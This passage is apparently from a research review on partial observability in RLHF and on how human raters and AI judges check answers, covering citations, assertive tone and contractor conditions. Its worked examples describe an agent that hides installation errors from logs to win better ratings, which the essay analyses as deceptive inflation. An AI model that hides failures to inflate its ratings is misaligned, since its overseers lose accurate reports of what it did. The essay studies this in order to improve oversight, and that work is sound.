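The theory holds the rater's belief fixed while the policy adapts to it, but in these examples the resulting policy often makes the belief wrong. In the CUDA case with an even chance of success, an agent with a trusting rater hides every error, so each log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure. A rater who noticed this would raise h to 1, and the agent would go back to logging its errors. The silent logs would then disappear, and the rater would have no evidence for staying suspicious.

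The NumPy case is worse. If the agent followed the best policy, a quiet log would always mean success, so the accurate level of trust would be 1. But at that level, skipping the installation looks better than doing it, so a rater with accurate beliefs about the best policy would steer the agent away from it.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked Emmons about this problem, and Emmons said the paper's authors had discussed it under the name "strategically choosing B". A rater might get better behaviour by deliberately staying more suspicious than the evidence warrants. That would work in the CUDA case, where any suspicion above 5/6 keeps the errors visible, but it can't produce the best policy in the NumPy case, where the rater can only choose between skipped work and long logs.

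The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves, understands the environment fully and reasons perfectly. Proposition D.1 shows that J_obs then equals J, because overestimates on some runs cancel underestimates on others. Such a rater could work out the average return without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues describe these conditions as unrealistic.

Even a correct average rating may not be enough for training. A rater who knows that exactly half of a policy's claims have support, but reads no sources, gives every report the same credit for support. The average rating is correct, but comparisons between reports reward support no more than the link check in the last section did.

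### Raters who could look but don't

The formal model is about information that the rater doesn't receive, but Emmons also sees it as a stand-in for limited reasoning. A chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect has information that its opponent lacks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to review everything an agent did. It restates the theory as an inequality, under which a worse policy can look best only if the evaluation errs in its favour by at least as much as its loss in true return.

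A source page that the rater never opens affects the rating no more than a page they can't open. We can therefore use the careful and hurried reports from the last section to test how well the theory fits. The careful report has nine working links and nine supported claims, and the hurried one has ten working links and five supported claims. Suppose each working link and each supported claim is worth 1 to the rater, so the true total is 18 for the careful report and 15 for the hurried one. The rater opens the links but doesn't read the pages, and assumes that some share of working links support their claims.

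| Assumed support | Careful report (true value 18) | Hurried report (true value 15) | Failure under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | 20.0 | deceptive inflation |
| 70% | 15.3 | 17.0 | both |
| 40% | 12.6 | 14.0 | overjustification |

Raters prefer the hurried report at every level of trust, because suspicion lowers the value of both reports by the same proportion. Suspicion helped in the CUDA example because it lowered the value of one particular log.

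The label changes from row to row, although the reports stay the same. In the last row, the hurried report counts as overjustification only because the rater underestimates it by 1, compared with 5.4 for the careful report. It gives the rater no extra evidence of support. Similarly, in the paper's own results, skipping NumPy under a trusting rater counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the agent has justified nothing.

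The definitions therefore don't separate neglect from faking. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the outputs changed in a way that made the rater think better of the unchecked part. The hurried report doesn't change the share of support the rater assumes, so it is a case of neglect.

The theorem's fit also depends on how the rater chooses what to skip. The theorem covers a rater who always opens the first three links, because the same report always leads to the same observation. It also covers a rater who consistently opens a page whenever a claim looks odd. With that rater, the policy can learn to write claims that don't look odd.

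The theorem does not cover random checks. Different raters then see different parts of the same report, and win rates no longer determine the average observed return. In one example from the last section, the hurried report had the lower average score but still won 78% of comparisons, so a learner working backwards from those wins would conclude that it was better. The equation relating returns to errors still holds, but training is not guaranteed to maximise J_obs. The theorem also does not cover raters who check more carefully after they catch a problem.

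### What a learner can recover from known beliefs

If the problem is that the learner ignores what the rater missed, one remedy is to tell the learner about it. Suppose developers know the rater's beliefs exactly and arrange those probabilities in a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can then determine B·G, the expected return of every log, up to a constant. The remaining question is whether it can recover G, the value of each run, from B·G.

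Often it can't. If some G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0, adding it to the true return changes no log's expected return, so the rater would make exactly the same choices. One restriction helps: a run's return must be a sum of rewards for the individual states it passes through. By Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a sum of state rewards with B·G′ = 0. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines everything that matters for behaviour.

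In the NumPy example it does contain only zero. The learner can find the penalty for a failure by comparing a failed attempt to install NumPy without Python with a run in which the agent did nothing. Adding that penalty back to the value of a run where NumPy failed after Python was in place gives the value of Python alone. At 90% trust, a log that doesn't mention NumPy looks worth 4.5 more than that. Since the learner knows the trust level, it can infer that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. At 10% trust, the log looks worth only 0.5 more, and 0.5/0.1 is again 5.

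In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the rater considers them equally likely, rewards of 0 for success with errors logged and 20 for success with errors hidden fit the feedback as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. A learner that infers the incorrect pair will hide errors again, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

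On AXRP, Emmons explained the difference in terms of mixtures. To separate the values of different outcomes, a learner needs feedback on those outcomes mixed in different proportions. If the rater always believes that two outcomes occur in the same ratio, the learner can't tell how much each is worth.

Citations that nobody reads have this problem. Suppose the rater assumes that 70% of working links support their claims, whatever the report looks like. If a working link and a supported claim are each worth 1, the rater values every working link at 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. The rater would make the same choices if working links were worth 1.7 and support were worth 0, so the ratings contain no evidence that the rater cares about support.

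Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning in four settings, two for each example, again with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the belief-aware version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA setting with p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, the belief-aware version still hid errors. The theory predicted ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and the researchers attributed the success in the other one to luck, so the real support for the method comes from the two NumPy settings. They also describe a case where a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would, so modelling beliefs is not always a safe improvement.

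If there is no ambiguity, developers would not need to get the beliefs exactly right, because Theorem 5.4 guarantees that sufficiently small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. Specifying B at all is harder, since developers must assign a probability to every complete history that could lie behind each observation. Li, Liu and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to the open-ended, free-form interactions typical of AI agents. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the theory's return counts the user's benefit only during the interaction and leaves out what happens if the user later acts on a false belief.

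### Modelling what raters notice

Lang and Patrick Forré made the approach less demanding in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). People reviewing a program don't imagine every sequence of events that could have produced it. They form impressions of a few features, such as whether it runs and whether it is secure. The newer theory therefore replaces probabilities over complete histories with the strength of each feature:

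true return = Σ value of feature × its actual strength
observed return = Σ value of feature × the strength the rater believes it has

This also covers a rater who sees everything but misunderstands it, such as someone who reads every line of a program and misses a security flaw.

Suppose a working program is worth 10 and a security flaw subtracts 20. If the rater never notices flaws, they rate every working program at 10, and any penalty for a flaw would fit the feedback. But if they notice the flaw in just one working program and rate it −10, the learner can infer the penalty of 20 and apply it to all the flawed programs the rater approved. More generally, the feedback determines the return if the actual features of every output are a weighted combination of feature profiles that the rater believes they have seen.

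By the same reasoning, a learner could infer how much a rater cares about support from the few cases where the rater opened a source. A single check could then inform the reward for every report, whereas in an ordinary audit each check affects the policy only through the penalties it leads to. But the learner would have to know which pages the rater read and recognise unsupported claims without the rater's help.

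Developers also don't need to know exactly which features a rater has in mind. They can use a richer set, as long as the same linear map turns both the actual strengths and the believed strengths in their model into the rater's. Lang and Forré call this covering. If the richer model covers the rater's model and its own feedback leaves no ambiguity, the learner recovers the correct return.

Ordinary RLHF corresponds to assuming that the rater's beliefs always match the facts. When they don't, this assumption fails to cover the rater's beliefs, and the learner infers the observed return instead of the true one. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, usually makes the same assumption and relies on the strong model's existing tendencies to move it toward what the supervisor meant.

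Lang and Forré suggest drawing the richer set of features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, adapted to mimic what human raters believe. They didn't test the idea. It would require a model that represents both what happened and what a rater would think had happened, and a way for developers to tell the two apart.

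## What raters read and check when they judge

The formal theory has to assume what raters observe, because preference data seldom records it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues measured part of what raters observe by tracking their mouse movements as they compared short chatbot answers.

### Which parts of an answer raters read

The study's 300 participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Each judged ten pairs of responses, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and the responses averaged about 136 words. The screen blurred all the text except what was under the mouse pointer, so the software could log which words each rater uncovered and for how long. The instructions asked raters to read both responses carefully and pick the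 more helpful one.

Raters returned to the prompt or a response in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected response in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% visited their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final confirmation before submitting. If that is right, raters mostly re-read an answer they already favour.

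Raters seldom skipped words at the start of a response, but they skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. The researchers suspect that raters recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. But the data would look similar if raters rejected some responses because the best part came late and they never reached it.

These raters predictably miss problems at the end of a response, just as a rater who always opens a report's first three links misses problems in the later ones. The effect could well be larger for long research reports, but this can't be confirmed from the study because it left out the longest tenth of the dataset.

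Raters did not agree very often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Raters who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often. Raters who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, probably because the choice was hard.

The share of words that raters covered was almost the same whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the ratings. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because three raters who all stop before the last paragraph can agree and still all miss an error in it.

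Raters may also read a passage closely without penalizing what is wrong with it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The rater lingered on that phrase but still chose the mayonnaise answer.

The blurred screen makes reading harder than usual, which may have encouraged skipping. Some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down, although a few thought the small window helped them focus. The software recorded only what people read on the screen, so it can't show whether anyone looked up a fact.

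### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied which errors raters catch. One group rated the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly from language models of the time. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in overall score. Factual errors and misstatements of the request were associated with much smaller drops.

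The raters who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so the typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time for searching.

These raters generally paid attention. The researchers hid test pairs among the others, in which one response answered a different request, and raters scored that response lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a response and let it influence how they judge specific errors.

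In their second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. New groups of raters marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates, and left refusals out of the comparison. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each kind of error, first according to the raters and then according to the researchers.

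| Instruction to the model | Factual error | Misstates the request | Repetition | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Sound cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 0.3 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 3.3 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 / 18.6 | 2.4 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 15.2 | 3.7 / 3.4 |

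Raters missed most factual errors in every style except the cautious one. Even if every error they marked was real, they missed at least 43% of the errors in cautious outputs and 91% in authoritative ones. They thought the authoritative outputs were the most accurate, but the researchers found about twice as many factual errors in them as in the cautious outputs. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

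By contrast, raters reported about as many formatting errors as the researchers found, or more. That fits the distinction between surface features and deep content, but the results for repetition fit it less well. Raters missed most of the repetition in authoritative and complex outputs, even though they needed no outside source to notice it. An impressive style apparently distracts raters even from flaws that are visible in the text itself.

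Complex language had a less consistent effect. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, but the researchers found fewer in the complex outputs.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each error type, or about 60 per style, and they knew what they were testing. In the first experiment, they counted only the most common answer among each output's raters, and they used a similar procedure in the second. If only one rater caught an error, the table usually wouldn't show it, so individual raters may have caught more errors than the figures suggest. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

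Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), so training on such scores might make a model more assertive. As some evidence for this, Hosking and colleagues found that answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from Cohere's Command 52B. But the models differ in size, data and much else, and Cohere also used preference scores to train Command, though by another method. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the ratings, and the researchers call it preliminary.

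The models Hosking and colleagues studied have dated more than their finding that assertiveness affects how accurate raters think an answer is. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) still lists this finding as established, along with raters' preference for answers that agree with them and the preference for longer answers in models that imitate human judgment. However, it cites only Hosking and colleagues for the effect of assertiveness.

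Newer evidence suggests that AI judges have a similar weakness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more confident and measured how far the judges' verdicts moved. With ordinary prompting, the probability of the favoured verdict shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. One alternative prompting method increased the shift to 8–14 points, and another reduced it to 2 or less. Replacing people with AI judges therefore doesn't remove the problem by itself, although a better prompt can apparently reduce it a lot.

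### Ratings from people with no opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference, because raters have to answer when they otherwise might not, and time pressure encourages snap judgments. For both points they rely on older research into surveys and decision-making, which found, for example, that answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". They did not vary the time limit or let raters abstain.

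Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people rate the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair rated by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers think this rater hadn't read the response carefully when giving it a 47.

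Such lapses did not look random in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which raters judged how harmful various requests were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random lapses would largely average out over many ratings, but a larger pool of similar raters would not remove this difference. The difference doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right.

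Most of this evidence concerns values and tastes, which raters can't settle by looking something up. With a factual claim, a rater who has no opinion could look up the answer. A rater who has to answer and doesn't look it up must rely on something else. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters seem to have relied partly on tone.

### Google's instructions to contract raters

Companies rarely publish what they tell their raters, but journalists have obtained some of Google's instructions. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with six people who rated answers for Google through outside firms. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, and they could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

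Three minutes is enough time to read short answers. Participants in the mouse-tracking study needed, on average, no more than about a minute and a half for two responses. The remaining time would allow a search or two, but hardly enough to carefully compare every claim with a source.

Raters judged helpfulness by properties such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to check that a response contained no inaccurate or misleading information, relying on what they already knew or a "quick web search". For helpfulness, the guidelines said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A rater who follows these instructions and scores specificity will often give an invented date as much credit as a real one.

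In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the error minor in the context of the question, which is defensible. But the contractors also rated answers about state laws and medication doses, often without relevant expertise, and a quick search is a much weaker safeguard for those answers.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contracting firm Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said that workers who worried about accuracy may have been working on tasks meant to assess tone or presentation.

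Raters for Google's later Gemini models were at first told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that this guideline had changed. The new one read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

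One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified. The change also removed something close to the "I don't know" option, which makes a big difference in surveys. The experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach. Raters judged one sentence at a time as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and they could research it online or use an AI fact-checking assistant if the screen showed one. The researchers discouraged skipping but allowed it, and they let raters state how confident they were.

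Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. Someone who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer has a confusing layout, and this does no harm if Google scores layout separately and leaves the medicine to a doctor. If a single overall score covers both, the rating becomes partial verification. Raters' notes could help Google separate the two cases, but the report does not establish what Google does with them.

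The company also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work. It had told Alba much the same in 2023. If so, these raters were not supplying the kind of training reward described in earlier sections. Their scores could still influence a model indirectly, for example if developers used them to decide which version to release. Either way, the guidelines and deadlines are evidence of how people checked answers at Google, but they don't show that the raters caused any particular fault in Bard or Gemini.

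Google's contractors are not the only data workers who are rushed. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who worked to an estimated task time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union campaigns for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. The survey also did not test how accurate the workers' ratings were.

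### Experts on higher pay

By 2026, AI companies were also hiring far more expensive raters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer attorneys that rate and that firms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs. Specialist knowledge and good pay should remove two common reasons for shallow checking, but they don't guarantee favourable conditions. Bitter's *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (2026) describes contractors with high pay but unpredictable work. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid workforce includes underemployed writers, recent graduates and people who do this work after a full-time job.

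Conditions can differ sharply between projects at the same firm. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article on professionals who train AI to do their former jobs, describes two assignments that a writer with the pseudonym Katya did for Mercor. In the first, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor cancelled that project within days.

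Her second assignment was to evaluate a chatbot's conversations with users, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

The experts in the first project spent their hours defining a good answer. As with any rubric, a judge still has to check each new output against that definition.

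*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several individual responses. Their guide asks for accuracy as well as a clear, natural and suitably warm style. None of the three steps is a separate fact check, so how much gets verified presumably depends on the rater.

Some of OpenAI's contractors were fired for using a chatbot to do their work, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices mostly add noise, but a chatbot's errors would tend to repeat, like those of any AI judge.

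Other contractors review the raters' work to catch this. They aren't allowed to use AI detection software, which is unreliable according to their instructions, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. A rater who works slowly and writes their own comments would show none of these signs, even if they hadn't checked any facts.

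## How readers and raters judge answers with citations

Citations are a good test of whether people judge an answer by its surface features or its content, because anyone can count the links without opening them. If people read the sources, they should like an answer less when it links to a page that doesn't support the claim. If they only notice that the links are there, a bad link should help an answer about as much as a good one.

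### Users' votes on Search Arena

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked their own questions of AI models with web search. Users saw answers from two anonymous models side by side and could vote for the answer they preferred. They cast 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added a term to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the gap in score between answers A and B becomes

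score gap = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β · d

Here d is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and β measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win.

To measure support, the researchers chose about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, and downloaded the cited pages. A pipeline built on language models split each answer into claims, paired each claim with its citation, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to the model.

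The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with a one-unit lead in supporting citations has a 57.1% chance of winning, compared with 56.8% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. As a group, voters behaved as if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, either because voters overlooked them or because the sample had too few of them to measure an effect.

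Some of the irrelevant pages weren't obviously off topic. Miroyan and colleagues found models that cited loosely related pages, invented connections, or drew inferences that departed subtly from the source. A voter would often have had to read the page to notice these problems.

The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational. Thorough answers probably contain more citations of every kind, so voters may have rewarded the thoroughness and ignored the citations. Labelling errors are another possible cause, because a pipeline that sometimes confused supporting pages with irrelevant ones would make the two coefficients more similar. Models that reasoned before answering tended to win even though they cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't reason first, so voters weren't simply counting links.

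### Researchers' votes on SciArena

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. They began with 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. They also opened the site to the public. Both models in a comparison received the same 30 passages from papers and abstracts, and the site removed formatting such as bold text from their answers.

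An AI model again labelled the citations, but this time irrelevant and contradicting ones formed a single class. The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (in the row above) |
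| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, having one unit more bad citations than its rival lowers an answer's chance of winning to about 46%. This comparison is less exact than it looks because it groups contradictory and irrelevant citations in a single class, so a strong dislike of contradictions could make it hard to see a tolerance for irrelevant pages.

The coefficients also don't prove that the researchers opened any papers. A model that misreports papers probably makes other mistakes too, and an expert may notice those instead. Training on the votes could still improve how well citations support claims, as rewarding working links can, until the model learns to impress experts in other ways while still misreporting papers.

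Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which annotators with doctoral-level training judged answers to research questions. Their statistical model estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The features include an answer's length and how much of its content the rival answer lacks. For SciArena, the model also lets the effects vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models.

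One feature is the diversity of citations, which they measure as entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer with ten citations, seven of them to the same paper and three to others, has a diversity of only about 1.4.

Experts preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity gap raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the citation-count gap lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects were larger on ResearchQA, at +11.7 and −6.5 points.

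The ResearchQA experts also penalised mismatched references, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A reference is mismatched if a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or if the text never cites an entry in the list. Such an error may be a sign of an invented source, but readers can find it without opening any sources, so the penalty isn't evidence that the experts checked whether the sources supported the claims. The estimated penalty may also be too high, because all 169 pairs compared the same two models and the analysis didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one model made more of these errors and was less popular for other reasons, the estimate would include some of the effect of those other reasons.

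### AI judges without the sources

The experts in both datasets could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four AI judges, which saw only the question and the two answers. They prompted the judges to consider the "appropriate use of citations", but the judges could not check whether a source supported a claim.

All four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the SciArena researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. They differed on quantity: Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points and Llama penalised them by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. None of the judges showed the experts' strong dislike of mismatched references, though 169 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect. The mismatches were in the text the judges were given, so lack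 of access can't explain this difference from the experts.

In a further test, the researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and changed nothing else. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years reduced how often the judges preferred that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Shuffling the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for only two judges. A person who clicked on the links would probably find the shuffled addresses the most serious fault. The judges also assessed plausibility poorly, since all of them penalised wrong years in the past more than years in the future.

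Stronger model judges also differ from researchers. The best judge Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with researchers' votes on SciArena 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate sample, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time.

Citations can also mislead AI models that aren't acting as judges. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real or fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates compared with prompts without citations. The largest increase, 3 to 22 points, occurred when true claims had fabricated citations.

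### Why the researchers' votes look different

The obvious explanation for the gap between Search Arena and SciArena is the raters' expertise. A researcher who knows the literature may recognise, without opening a cited paper, that an answer misreports it, while a member of the public usually can't.

But expertise doesn't always have this effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a third voting site, ScienceArena, whose invited voters were PhD students and faculty members. In its literature-review category, the number of citations had "an almost decisive effect" on votes when one answer clearly cited more works than the other. Answers that cited fewer works but interpreted them more deeply often lost. The paper gives examples but no coefficients, and the losing answer in one example cited only five references, so it may simply have been a poor literature review. Still, expert voters can evidently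 treat a long list of references as a sign of quality.

Access to the sources explains some of the difference between people and AI judges, but probably little of the difference between SciArena's voters and Search Arena's. SciArena's researchers could open the papers, and Search Arena's answers cited pages on the open web. The two groups may have differed in how willing they were to look. The analyses of votes didn't account for whether voters had opened the sources, so they can't distinguish experts who checked them from those who already knew the material.

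The choice of statistical model affects the results for citation counts. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations, while the reanalysis found a negative effect using largely the same votes. The reanalysis holds diversity constant, and an extra citation that adds no diversity often repeats a source the answer has already cited. The experts' apparent preference for fewer citations may therefore be mainly a dislike of repetition. Search Arena's preference for more citations might also shrink with the same controls.

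Expertise is a more plausible explanation for the difference over unsupported citations than the statistical model, because both sites used similar versions of Bradley-Terry for that analysis. But the sites also differed in their questions, formatting, sources and voter training. A direct test would be to show experts and the public the same answers and record which sources each person opened.

### Experiments that add or remove citations

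Experiments can avoid the problem of correlation by varying the citations without changing the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got valid links, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

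Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than "valid" ones. The researchers found the valid links by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer, so the links were on topic, but nobody confirmed that they supported the answer.

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its address. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the address was apparently enough to remove the trust that random citations otherwise added.

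That last comparison is weak because it uses only some of the 193 checked answers, and people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The main results are also less certain than their p-values imply, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten.

In a larger, preregistered experiment, readers were even less sensitive to bad links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid or hallucinated references raised them as much as valid ones did. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and people who hadn't worked in technology, which fits the idea that expertise offers some protection.

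The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations lead to less trust than good ones, possibly because they used different kinds of bad citation. A link taken from someone else's question looks wrong as soon as readers see its address, but a hallucinated reference can look relevant.

Citations don't raise trust in every setting. In Li and Aral's experiment, the effect was significant for three of nine topics, including inflation policy, but not for others such as vaccines or gun control. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine, with or without icons for its sources. The icons made little difference, and trust and perceived accuracy were often no higher than with no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of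 indicator no longer affected their trust. However, participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of appearing to have sources.

### How often people open a source

In everyday use, people click on sources even less often than Ding's participants hovered over them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. When a Google search page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

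The 1% figure could be slightly low, because the researchers counted at most three sources per overview and retrieved the pages in April 2025, after the searches in March. It also covers all kinds of searches, including many where an error would hardly matter.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references. The students left most of the sources unopened. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were poor. The sample of 12 students at one university is too small and narrow to establish a general rate, and some students may have judged an answer from what they already knew.

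People describe their own checking habits more favourably than the browsing data suggests. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. This doesn't strictly contradict the browsing data, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they check sometimes. In interviews for the same project, one participant said they probably wouldn't click if they were in a rush, because it would be "extra work".

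### Ordinary users and paid raters

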